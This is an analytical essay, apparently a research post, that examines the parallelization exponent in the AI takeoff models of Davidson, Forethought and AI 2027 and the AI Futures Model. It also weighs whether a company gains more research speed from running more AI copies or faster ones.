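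The sizes of these teams were also not random. Promising open-source projects attract volunteers, and successful scientists win grants and hire people. Their large teams may have been productive for reasons unrelated to size, which would make λ look too high. Commercial managers may add staff to projects that are going badly, which would make λ look too low. These opposite biases could explain part of the gap between the λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in ISBSG's records and the 0.66 to 0.80 on GitHub.

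Finally, results for a single team may not carry over to a company or a field. Members of a software team work on one shared product, so their losses come mainly from coordination. A company can avoid much of this loss by dividing its researchers among separate projects. Suppose λ is 0.7 within a team. A single team of 1,000 people then does 126 times the work of one person, while 100 teams of ten together do about 500 times the work of one person, provided that no team repeats another's work or has to wait for its results. The second arrangement has an overall exponent of 0.9. Duplication between teams would lower that exponent, but studies of one project or research group at a time cannot detect such duplication.

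## Which values do Davidson's and Forethought's models use?

Forecasters who model AI takeoff have chosen λ mostly by judgement. Tom Davidson used 0.7 in a 2023 model and 0.6 in the Forethought model that he and Tom Houlden published in August 2025. λ applies more broadly in the 2023 model, where it shrinks every gain in research effort, even when AI only makes the same people faster. The Forethought model treats speed separately, at least when it estimates the first effects of automation.

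### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson wrote the earlier model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and estimates how long AI would take to reach 100%. The median estimate is about three years. The model measures progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model draws on Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecasts of AI timelines and on economists' models of automation. As AI automates more of the economy, more money and labour go into chips and software, so effective compute grows faster.

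Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users change the model's assumptions in an online "playground". One of them is the "parallelization penalty", and its best-guess setting is 0.7. The model combines the inputs to research into a single measure of effort, raises that to the power λ, and adds the result to a running total:

new total = old total + (research effort)^λ

The model does this for both chips and software, which improve as their totals grow. Doubling research effort multiplies the amount added in each period by about 1.6.

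The support for 0.7 is weak. Trent Kannegieter, in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), looked up the source that the playground cites for it, a 2020 study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu. On the cited page, Besiroglu mentions the meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, whose average is about 0.2. His own estimates are lower, from 0.02 to 0.13. Even at 0.13, doubling research effort would speed up progress by only 9%.

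Kannegieter then lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.1 and left the other settings unchanged. Under the best-guess settings, the date of full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who repeated the test with the playground's aggressive settings found a delay of only two years. These delays are short for such a large change in λ. A thousandfold increase in research effort speeds up progress by a factor of 126 at 0.7 but only by a factor of 2 at 0.1. The delays are probably short because spending more on chips also raises effective compute in the model, and λ doesn't apply to that spending.

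Davidson replied that the low estimates probably exaggerate the penalty for AI, because they partly reflect rising salaries and falling researcher quality. Davidson had chosen the model's investment growth with the number of researchers in mind, so the model did not need to account for salaries again. Quality does not fall as AI copies are added, because the thousandth copy of a system is as capable as the first. These are good reasons to use a value above 0.13, but they do not show that it should be 0.7, and Davidson conceded that the penalty might still be too mild.

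Kannegieter also expected AI research to be unusually wasteful, because rival companies and countries would chase the same discoveries and inexperienced investors would fund hopeless projects. That argument applies to research worldwide, which the 2023 model covers, not to AI copies inside one company.

### When the same researchers get faster

One commenter on Kannegieter's review raised a different problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the value of λ. Suppose an AI system takes over enough of the coding that the same researchers all work twice as fast. Nobody has joined the field, so research should go twice as fast. But the model raises the doubled effort to the power 0.7, as it would any other increase, so research goes only 1.6 times as fast.

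The objection is sound, and the error grows with the speedup. If every researcher worked thirty times as fast, the model would count only about an 11-fold gain (30^0.7). Other things may hold such researchers back, especially waiting for experiments, but a penalty for crowding is the wrong way to model that wait, which a modeller can represent directly.

### Forethought's equations

The 2025 model is much narrower. It leaves out the wider economy, investment and chip design, and begins when a company has already automated its AI research. Forethought holds the company's computing power fixed from then on and asks how fast software alone would improve. Leaving aside some scaling constants, the model has three equations:

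rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, R is the research input, and a and d are constants. L and C are thinking work and experiment compute, as before. The first equation is the Jones equation with R as the measure of research effort. The third equation creates the feedback loop, because AI now does the thinking work and better software provides more of it.

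Dividing the first equation by S and substituting the other two gives the growth rate of software. While C stays fixed, the result is simple:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Forethought uses a combined exponent, p, because λ appears here only multiplied by α. The middle value of p is 0.3. To reflect uncertainty, the simulations draw p from a log-uniform distribution between 0.15 and 0.6, so a value between 0.15 and 0.3 is as likely as one between 0.3 and 0.6.

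Forethought gives its reason for choosing 0.6 in a footnote, where Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they know of no good evidence about the parameter and refer readers to the discussion in the 2023 playground. That discussion cites Besiroglu to support a default of 0.7, but Besiroglu's estimates are far lower. The footnote also does not explain why Forethought chose 0.6 instead of 0.7. Forecasters discussing the parameter online have proposed middle values of 0.4 and 0.55, and they also acknowledge that there is little evidence.

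The labour share of 0.5 is also an assumption. It means that doubling the speed of every researcher, with no extra compute, would make software progress 41% faster.

If α stays at 0.5, the range for p implies a range for λ that is twice as wide, from 0.3 (when p is 0.15) to 1.2 (when p is 0.6). With a λ of 1.2, AI copies would make each other more productive. A modeller who finds that implausible can still reach a p of 0.6, for example with a λ of 0.8 and an α of 0.75. The combined exponent is the same in both cases, but the amount a company gains from faster copies differs, because that gain depends only on α.

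### The fifteenfold speedup

Before running the simulations, Forethought needs to know how much software progress speeds up at the moment of full automation. "Full automation" could mean anything from one slightly better AI system per employee to a million of them, so Forethought defines it as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast.

For this estimate, Forethought applies λ to the number of copies but not to their speed, which answers the commenter's objection. At the middle values, the extra copies multiply research speed by 2.8 and their speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15. The company does 900 times as much thinking work as before, so if λ applied to all of it, the speedup would be 900^0.3, or 7.7. Exempting speed from the penalty therefore roughly doubles the estimate.

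The result is moderately sensitive to λ. The table keeps α at 0.5.

| λ | Speedup from 30 times as many copies | Speedup when they are also 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 18 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 30 |

Forethought compared its figure of 15 with what AI researchers expect. Five researchers considering the same scenario estimated that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought doubled this to 10 for software progress, because it attributes about half of recent AI progress to software and the rest to growing compute. When the same researchers considered each source of speedup separately, such as fewer bugs or more experiments at small scale, their answers were almost three times as high, which gives 28 for software. People interviewed for the AI 2027 project thought they would progress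 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a speedup of 21 under some further assumptions.

The equation's result therefore falls within the range of the survey-based estimates, 10 to 28. This only mildly supports a λ of 0.6, because the range is so wide that it also includes the results for a λ of 0.4 (11) and a λ of 0.9 (25), with α at 0.5.

Forethought then adopted a median of 8, lower than all of these figures, with a range of 2 to 32. It chose a lower median because it expects weaker AI systems to have already sped up research before full automation and used up some of the easiest improvements, leaving less for the fully automated company to gain. Changing λ alone would give a speedup of 8 only if λ were about 0.22, which is a far harsher parallelization penalty. Forethought does not propose that value, but its allowance for earlier AI has about the same effect on the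 first jump.

The simulations draw the initial speedup directly from the range of 2 to 32 instead of calculating it from p. A simulation can therefore combine an initial speedup of 32 with a p of 0.15, which should mean that extra copies are of little use. λ has its most direct effect on the size of the initial speedup, and the simulations omit that effect.

### Acceleration after full automation

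What p does in the simulations is set how quickly progress speeds up or slows down after the jump. Each time software doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(p − β), so the time needed for the next doubling changes by the inverse, 2^(β − p). Since r is p/β, Forethought can write this without β:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, the factor is 0.966, so each doubling of software takes 3.4% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, the doubling time has fallen to 71% of its starting value. Over the same ten doublings, it falls to 84% if p is 0.15 and to 50% if p is 0.6.

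Forethought describes p as "less important" than its other parameters, and the formula shows why. Progress accelerates if 1/r − 1 is negative, which depends only on r. The exponent p multiplies that quantity, so it can strengthen or weaken the trend but not reverse it. If r is below 1, a higher p makes progress slow sooner, and if r is 1, p has no effect.

Forethought assumes that software, measured by how many copies' worth of work it provides, has recently doubled every three months. With an initial speedup of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. The table shows how many months ten doublings take when one parameter varies across Forethought's range and the others stay at their middle values, with r constant throughout.

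| Parameter | At the low end of its range | At the high end of its range |
|---|---|---|
| p (0.15 to 0.6) | 3.5 months | 2.8 months |
| r (0.4 to 3.6) | 22 months | 2.1 months |
| Initial speedup (2 to 32) | 13 months | 0.8 months |

In the full simulations, p matters even less when r starts at 1.2, because r falls during the simulation. Forethought assumes that software has a limit and lowers r by an equal step with each doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit. In the middle estimate, that limit is 11 years of recent AI progress away, which Forethought converts to 44 doublings. With these values, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, and progress begins to slow. After ten doublings, the doubling time is 93%, 87% or 76% of its starting value for the same three values of p.

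The paper's headline results therefore depend mainly on the initial speedup, the distance to the limit and r. Within one year, software improvements produced at least three years of AI progress at recent rates in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years in 18%.

### Holding r fixed or holding β fixed

All of this assumes that r stays the same when p changes. Forethought samples the two independently, although both contain λ and α, on the grounds that historical data provide some evidence about r but very little about p. If r is known to be 2 and p is high, then β must also be high for the model to match history.

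Forethought's estimate of r does not use λ. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of training computer-vision models doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Forethought raises this to 4 because more efficient training also makes models more capable and because the 1.4 leaves out improvements after a model's initial training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because experiment compute will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever-larger hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before full automation.

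Lowering r from 4 to 3 fits poorly with an α of 0.5. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the research workforce in the past, the model's own equations imply that freezing it should halve r to 2. The remaining steps would then give a final r of about 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Forethought argues that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies cannot run more such experiments than before, and a freeze would slow their research less than the raw growth in compute suggests.

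*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the earlier Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson, also focuses on whether progress accelerates, and r is enough to answer that. The two major obstacles it examines are the fixed supply of compute and the time needed to train each new model, not crowding among AI researchers.

If β is fixed at 0.25 and α at 0.5, r is twice λ, so progress accelerates only if λ is above 0.5. Forethought's value of 0.6 is slightly above this threshold, and the 0.4 that some forecasters prefer is below it. Lowering p to 0.15 would reduce r to 0.6, and after ten doublings the doubling time would be twice its starting value. Raising p to 0.6 would increase r to 2.4, and after ten doublings the doubling time would be 9% of its starting value.

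Whether to hold r or β fixed depends on why λ is uncertain. A forecaster may not know how large the parallelization penalty has been for human researchers. That uncertainty does not change the historical record, so Forethought is right to keep r fixed in this case. But the record comes from human researchers, and AI copies may work together better or worse than people do. A forecaster who expects such a difference should keep β fixed and let r change, because the difficulty of finding the next improvement does not depend on how well researchers work together. Suppose λ was 0.6 for the humans who produced the data. If it is 0.7 for AI copies, r rises from 1.2 to 1.4. If it is 0.4, r falls to 0.8, and progress slows down from the first doubling.

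## What penalty did AI 2027 and its successor model apply?

The takeoff supplement to AI 2027 gives no value for λ, the power to which Davidson and Forethought raise the number of researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead guessed that a company with thirty times as many researchers would do research three times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.32. The AI Futures Model, which replaced their forecast in December 2025, has an explicit exponent of about 0.5. Despite the higher exponent, the newer model gets less out of extra copies, because it applies the exponent to coding alone and a shortage of experiment compute then limits what the extra code can achieve.

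### Thirty times as many researchers

The guess is part of an estimate for a "superhuman AI researcher". Kokotajlo and Lifland define this as an AI system that does the job of a company's best human researcher thirty times as fast. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. They estimate that such a system would have an AI R&D progress multiplier of 25. One way they reach that figure is to start with the company's human staff and change one thing at a time.

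| Change | Effect on the speed of software progress | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Everyone is as good as the company's best researcher | 2.5 | 1.25 to 5 |
| The researchers are copies and lack variety | about 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| All four together | 26 | 8 to 139 |

(They give only a range for the loss of variety. The 0.5 is the value that makes the other factors multiply to 26.)

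The 7 comes from informal polls about compute. Someone who works thirty times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own work. Six AI safety researchers, asked how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, gave a median answer of 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies relies more on compute, and extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute. They got 22% of the normal rate, which reduces a speedup of 30 to about 7. Their formula actually gives 26%, for a speedup of nearly 8. Using the poll's 60% would have given 14. Lifland preferred a figure of about 10, since AI systems don't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo kept the 7.

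The factor of 3 has even less support. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that experiment compute would be the main limit by this point, so they listed ways in which more researchers could make better use of it. The extra researchers could monitor experiments and stop those no longer worth continuing, put more thought into designing each experiment and interpreting its results, or work on subjects that need few expensive experiments, such as the theory of machine learning. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave no calculation to get from this list to a factor of 3, and they were unsure enough to give a range of 1.5 to 6.

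Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of skill by asking eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everyone is as good as the company's best researcher and one where everyone is as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first company would progress 6.25 times as fast. Some researchers at a real company are already at the top level, so Kokotajlo and Lifland used the square root of that figure, 2.5. They also applied a discount for lack of variety, because copies of one system may share the same blind spots, and they describe this discount as a wild guess.

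### From a factor of three to an exponent

If thirty times as many researchers make progress three times as fast, the exponent is log 3 / log 30, or 0.32. The speedup range of 1.5 to 6 gives exponents from 0.12 to 0.53. At 0.32, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 25%.

This figure already accounts for the shortage of experiment compute, so it is comparable to Forethought's combined exponent p of 0.3, not its λ of 0.6. The two forecasts therefore apply nearly the same penalty to parallel labour.

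The table implies a value for λ if the two exponents combine as they do in Forethought's model. The compute shortage should then be the only reason that a thirtyfold gain in speed makes research about 7 times as fast rather than 30. Since 30^0.57 is about 7, the labour share α is 0.57. Dividing the exponent for parallel labour, 0.32, by 0.57 gives a λ of 0.56, close to Forethought's value. The range for the effect of parallel labour gives a λ between 0.21 and 0.92. With Lifland's preferred 10 in place of 7, λ falls to 0.48, because less of the loss is then due to compute and more to crowding.

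Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", suggests a harsher penalty. This system also runs 30 times as many agents at 30 times human speed, but it automates only coding. They put the total speedup of coding at about 100. Speed alone provides a factor of 30, so more agents and better agents together add a factor of only 3.3. This implies that λ for coding is at most 0.35. Experiment compute can't explain the low value, because writing code doesn't require waiting for experiments. But the 100 is a round number, and changing it would have little effect on the rest of the estimate. Once coding takes almost no time, making it three times faster hardly changes the speed of research. Their overall multiplier for this milestone is only 5.

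Whether to count the copies' lack of variety as part of the parallelization penalty depends on the comparison. If it halves the benefit of the extra copies, thirty times as many make progress only 1.5 times as fast, and the exponent falls to 0.12. That exponent is relevant to a company that replaces a varied human staff with copies of one system. But the company suffers this loss once, when it makes the switch, and in the estimate the loss doesn't grow with the number of copies. In a comparison between two companies that both use copies, the loss affects both and mostly cancels out.

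### Checking the guess against a survey

Kokotajlo and Lifland were reassured that a survey of five researchers, which Forethought also used, gave almost the same total. The researchers' answers imply that software progress would be about ten times as fast with thirty copies of each employee working at thirty times the speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this speedup by 2.5 to account for skill, which gave 24 after rounding.

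The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker support than it seems. The survey respondents imagined copies of every employee, so the imagined workforce was as varied as the real one, and Kokotajlo and Lifland applied no discount for lack of variety when they used the answers. The comparable figures are those before the adjustments for skill and variety, which are 10 for the survey and 21 (7 × 3) for the step-by-step estimate. If speed alone gives a factor of 7, the survey result leaves a factor of only 1.4 for thirty times as many copies, which is an exponent of about 0.1. But the 7 may equally be too high, since nobody asked the respondents about speed and the number of copies separately.

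A further method points the other way. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed every way in which superhuman researchers could speed up progress, estimated the speedup from each and multiplied the estimates together. They rejected the result, 417, as too high. The list included an improvement in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, that would come from having so many researchers. They put this improvement at a factor of 2 to 8. Their successor model leaves this improvement out.

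The factor of 3 directly affects how quickly superintelligence arrives in the forecast. The next milestone is a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland set at ten times that of the superhuman researcher. In their simulations, the median time between the two milestones is 0.3 years, or about three and a half months. If thirty times as many researchers made progress only 1.5 times as fast, both multipliers would halve and the step would take about seven months. If they made progress 6 times as fast, it would take less than two months.

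### The workforce in the scenario

*AI 2027* itself makes a similar conversion. In the scenario, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3 in the spring of 2027. They do as much coding as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times normal speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland say 50,000 is about thirty times the number of human researchers they expect the company to have. With thirty times the workers at thirty times the speed, the company has about 900 times as much coding labour as before, without counting the copies' higher skill.

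A fourfold speedup from 900 times the labour would correspond to an exponent of 0.2, but this is not an estimate of λ or p. The factor of 900 includes the copies' speed as well as their number, and Agent-3 automates only coding. Human scientists still choose most of the experiments, and they don't work any faster. The speedup is therefore small partly because the work needs their judgement, which would limit progress even if the copies never got in each other's way.

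Later in the scenario, the number of copies hardly matters. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, estimated the number and speed of the copies the leading company would run in each quarter of 2027.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second | AI R&D progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 4 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 50 |
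| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 |

Between the first quarter and the last, the number of copies doubles and their speed nearly doubles. Without a parallelization penalty or a compute shortage, this would make research less than four times as fast. But the multiplier rises 500-fold, so almost all of the increase must come from AI systems that are better at research. A different exponent would change the first jump but leave most of the later acceleration unchanged.

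Dean's allocation of compute also assumes that researchers will be plentiful and experiments scarce. Dean kept the share of the company's compute that runs AI researchers at 6% throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%, because additional researchers would have too little experiment compute to work with. Dean expected the returns to additional copies to diminish further in 2028. Like the takeoff supplement, *Compute Forecast* does not state an exponent.

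### The exponent in the AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replaced these estimates with a set of equations called the AI Futures Model. The model divides AI research into coding and research taste. Coders turn ideas into experiments, and taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The parallelization exponent applies only to coding.

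The model begins by adding up the coding work of humans and AI systems. It treats coding as a range of tasks that AI takes over one by one, and plentiful labour on some tasks makes up only slightly for a shortage on others. The total, L, is a quantity of parallel labour. The model then converts this to serial labour, meaning the equivalent gain in speed for a fixed team:

serial coding labour = L^λ

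With λ at about 0.5, multiplying parallel coding labour by 100 has the same effect as making the original coders work ten times as fast. The model uses the same exponent for human and AI coders, though its developers agree that separate exponents would be better.

The next equation combines coding with experiment compute, C, to give the rate at which the company completes experiments:

experiment throughput = (w × C^(ζρ) + (1 − w) × L^(λρ))^(1/ρ)

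Here w is the weight of compute and ρ (rho) describes how easily coding can replace compute. The exponent ζ (zeta) is a penalty on compute itself. Its default value is 0.65, so doubling experiment compute counts as an increase of only 57%. Research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by taste, and it improves software according to the Jones equation.

This model differs from Forethought's mainly in ρ. If ρ were 0, the equation would reduce to Forethought's form, in which enough extra researchers can produce any speedup. The middle estimate of ρ is −0.155, and with any negative value, compute limits how fast the company can complete experiments, however much coding labour it adds. The developers are very unsure where that limit is, and their 90% range for the speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

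The table shows what the equation implies if the ceiling is 20 (the geometric middle of that range) and compute, taste and ρ stay the same.

| Coding labour, as a multiple of its starting level | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 13 |

At the default λ, thirty times as much coding labour makes research 1.8 times as fast. Moving the ceiling to either end of the developers' range changes this to 1.2 or 2.5, both below the 3 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for AI 2027. A single value of p can't summarise the model, because the gain from each further increase in labour shrinks as the ceiling gets closer. The first thirtyfold increase has the same effect as a combined exponent of 0.17, but going from a thousand to a million times the labour matches one of 0.11.

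Extra copies do less in the new model than in AI 2027, partly because they can only write code. In AI 2027, having more researchers also improved the design and choice of experiments, which the new model counts as taste. The new model calculates a company's taste as the average across its researchers, leaving out humans whom the AI systems surpass. A thousand copies therefore have the same taste as one copy. This is reasonable if a company's judgement depends on how good its researchers are, but too pessimistic if many copies can debate a plan and find flaws that one would miss.

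### How much the exponent changes the forecast

Changing λ from 0.3 to 0.7 doubles the speedup from a thousand times as much coding labour, but it appears to affect the model's dates much less. The best evidence comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with separate exponents for labour and compute. METR varied each parameter while drawing the others from their usual ranges, and recorded the median year in which AI would do 99% of AI R&D. That year depended most on the difficulty exponent β and on how quickly AI takes over research tasks, while all other parameters had modest effects. METR also concluded that simplifying the AI Futures Model mostly preserves its results.

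In the full model, the date at which AI takes over all coding depends heavily on how quickly AI systems become able to do longer tasks. The speed of the takeoff after that depends most on how quickly their research taste improves as they become more capable. In their main sensitivity results, the developers also highlight the ceiling on gains from coding and the slowdown a company would suffer with a tenth of its experiment compute, but they don't highlight λ.

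The model's equations suggest why. When coding labour is already abundant, more of it brings the company only slightly closer to the ceiling, however harsh the penalty is. For progress to keep accelerating without extra compute, taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. The developers call this acceleration a "taste-only singularity", and it happens in 38% of the simulations that use Lifland's parameters. The condition for it compares the growth of taste with β and doesn't involve λ. In Forethought's model, by contrast, a lower λ can turn acceleration into a slowdown if β stays fixed.

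Moving to an explicit model lengthened the developers' forecasts. With Lifland's median parameters, the expected date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of that came from including experiment compute, which the earlier timelines model had left out. Another two years came from expecting less help from AI before that milestone, partly because the earlier model had not accounted for ideas getting harder to find. The developers did not attribute any of the delay to the parallelization penalty alone.

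### What changed in 2026

The group updated its forecasts several times in 2026, mostly by changing other parts of the model. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecast to rely mainly on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and expected it to reach about 20 when coding is fully automated. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April had given an average of 4.

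The exponent affects how to interpret such answers. Suppose engineers who report an uplift of 4 mean they get as much done as a team four times as large. With λ at 0.5, the model treats this as a doubling of speed. But if they mean that each of them works four times as fast, the uplift is equivalent to having 16 times as many engineers. The two readings give different starting points for the forecast, and a survey that asks only about "productivity" can't distinguish them.

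The August update also added a delay that no exponent can represent, the time needed to train a new AI system before the company benefits from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also allowed for sequential steps that the equations might have missed. According to the AI Futures Project, the takeoff must last at least six months in a quarter of Halstead's simulations, however many AI researchers the company has.

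By November, AI was speeding up progress more than the model had predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

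They stress that speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 takes far more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the AI Futures Model's equation, if the ceiling is 20 and AI contributes only by adding coding labour, reaching 1.7 takes about 170 times as much coding labour at a λ of 0.3, 22 times as much at 0.5 and 9 times as much at 0.7. The true requirement would be higher, because overall progress also depends on growth in training compute, which AI has done less to speed up.

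The surprise could therefore mean that the model's parallelization penalty was too harsh. But it could also mean that AI systems had begun to improve research taste, that they had automated more coding than expected, or that experiment compute was less of a limit than assumed. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion about which assumption had failed.

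For their new forecast, they kept the existing parameter ranges and discarded the simulations that did not match the 1.7 speedup. The rest reach a superhuman AI researcher at a median date of February 2027. The date moves later if the simulations must also match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in that time is slower than is typical of simulations that match only the 1.7. Simpler methods, such as extrapolating the share of R&D tasks that Anthropic has automated, point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations continue a recent trend directly, so they don't require an assumption about how much each additional copy contributes.

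## Is it better to run more copies or faster ones?

A company with a fixed stock of chips can run many AI researchers slowly or fewer of them quickly. If λ applies to the number of copies, N, but not to their speed, s, then together they contribute

thinking work = N^λ × s

Extra speed avoids the parallelization penalty because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Forethought therefore estimates that running AI researchers 30 times faster would speed up research by a factor of 5.5, while running 30 times as many copies would speed it up by a factor of only 2.8.

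If the chips produced the same total number of tokens per second however many copies they ran, halving the number of copies would double the speed of each. Thinking work would then rise by a factor of 2^(1 − λ), which is 1.3 when λ is 0.6 and 1.5 when λ is 0.4. With any λ below 1, the company would do best with a few extremely fast copies. Real chips produce fewer tokens in total when they run copies faster, so the best choice depends on both λ and the number of tokens lost.

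### A harsh penalty makes speed more valuable

Davidson used this trade between copies and speed to answer Kannegieter, who had argued that the 2023 takeoff model assumed too mild a penalty. Davidson replied that if the penalty is harsh, a company gains enormously by running fewer copies much faster. A harsh penalty could therefore increase the boost when AI takes over research. A company that employs humans can hire more of them but can't make each one think thirty times as fast.

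Switching entirely from extra copies to speed gains more when the parallelization penalty is harsher (a lower λ), but the total after switching is the same. Suppose an AI workforce has 900 times the thinking capacity of the human staff it replaces, ignoring experiment compute and any loss of tokens. Using all of that capacity for extra copies raises thinking work 59-fold at a λ of 0.6 and 15-fold at 0.4. Using it all for speed raises thinking work 900-fold in both cases. A lower λ raises the final total only if the company runs fewer copies than it had human researchers, because having a smaller team then reduces thinking work by less.

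The 2023 model itself can't represent this trade, because it applies λ to speed as well as numbers.

### What the chips allow

In the compute supplement to AI 2027, Dean calculated how far a company could trade the number of copies against their speed, in either direction. The calculation uses 1,000 units of a chip that a leading company might design for itself by 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

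To produce a token, a chip must read the whole model from its memory, along with a stored record of the text that each copy is working on. One reading of the model can serve many copies at once, but each copy's record takes up space. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model fills 5 and Dean reserved 1.8 for other uses, which leaves 11 terabytes, enough for the records of 440 copies. Records for more copies would spill into slower memory. The chip can read the model and all 440 records, 16 terabytes in total, 45 times a second, so 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

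To run copies faster, the company can spread one model over ten chips, which read different parts of it at the same time, and run only ten copies on each group. Each group then has much less to read and can read it ten times as fast. The same 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Spreading the model over more chips eventually stops helping, because the chips have to pass intermediate results to each other for every token.

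The first option has 440 times the copies and the second has 30 times the speed. If an agent that produces tokens 30 times as fast also finishes its tasks 30 times as fast, the options tie when

440^λ = 30, so λ = 0.56

Forethought's 0.6 is above this break-even value, so the many slow copies do 29% more thinking work than the few fast ones. The AI Futures Model's 0.5 is below it, so the fast copies do 43% more than the slow ones. In Forethought's model, a shortage of experiment compute shrinks either advantage but doesn't change which option is better, because α applies equally to the number of copies and their speed.

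The tie is sensitive to the hardware assumptions. Dean's figure of 1,350 tokens a second doesn't include any delay between the ten chips. If that delay halved the speed, the break-even exponent would fall to 0.44.

A company can also choose an option between the two extremes, and usually should. The table compares four ways of using the 1,000 chips. Dean's forecast for early 2027 is 300,000 copies on 4,000 chips, or 75,000 copies per 1,000 chips, working at about 20 times human speed. The third row applies the same method to ten-chip groups that each serve 200 copies instead of ten. The last four columns show thinking work relative to the first row.

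| Copies | Tokens per second | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75,000 | 230 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 20,000 | 720 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 2.6 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The third option beats both extremes for any λ between about 0.2 and 0.9. When a group of chips serves only ten copies, nearly all the data it reads is the model's weights, so serving twenty times as many copies less than doubles the amount it reads. The fastest extreme therefore gives up many copies for a modest gain in speed.

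Dean guessed that companies would value copies and speed about equally through 2027. Dean expected a slight shift towards speed in 2028, both because adding more copies has diminishing returns and because factories would by then have had time to produce the hardware that AI systems had invented in 2027.

### Time spent waiting

All of these comparisons assume that task speed rises in proportion to token speed. Agents also spend time running programs, searching files and waiting for results, and faster token generation doesn't shorten that time.

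OpenAI's Ultrafast mode allows a rough correction. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol can produce up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times the standard speed. But *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that when Cerebras ran the model on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks, the whole job went only 5.6 times as fast.

If the tokens really came 14 times as fast in that test, about 12% of the original time went to something other than producing them, so no token speed could make the work more than about nine times as fast. Dean's thirtyfold gain would shrink to sevenfold, and the fast copies would tie with the 440,000 slow ones at a λ of 0.32 instead of 0.56. This slightly understates the case for fast copies, because they would spend four fifths of their time waiting, and the chips could serve other copies in the meantime.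 With five times as many fast copies, the tie is at a λ of 0.43.

Waiting reduces the speedup less at moderate speeds. Dean's middle option produces tokens 5.1 times as fast as the slowest option and would finish tasks about 3.5 times as fast.

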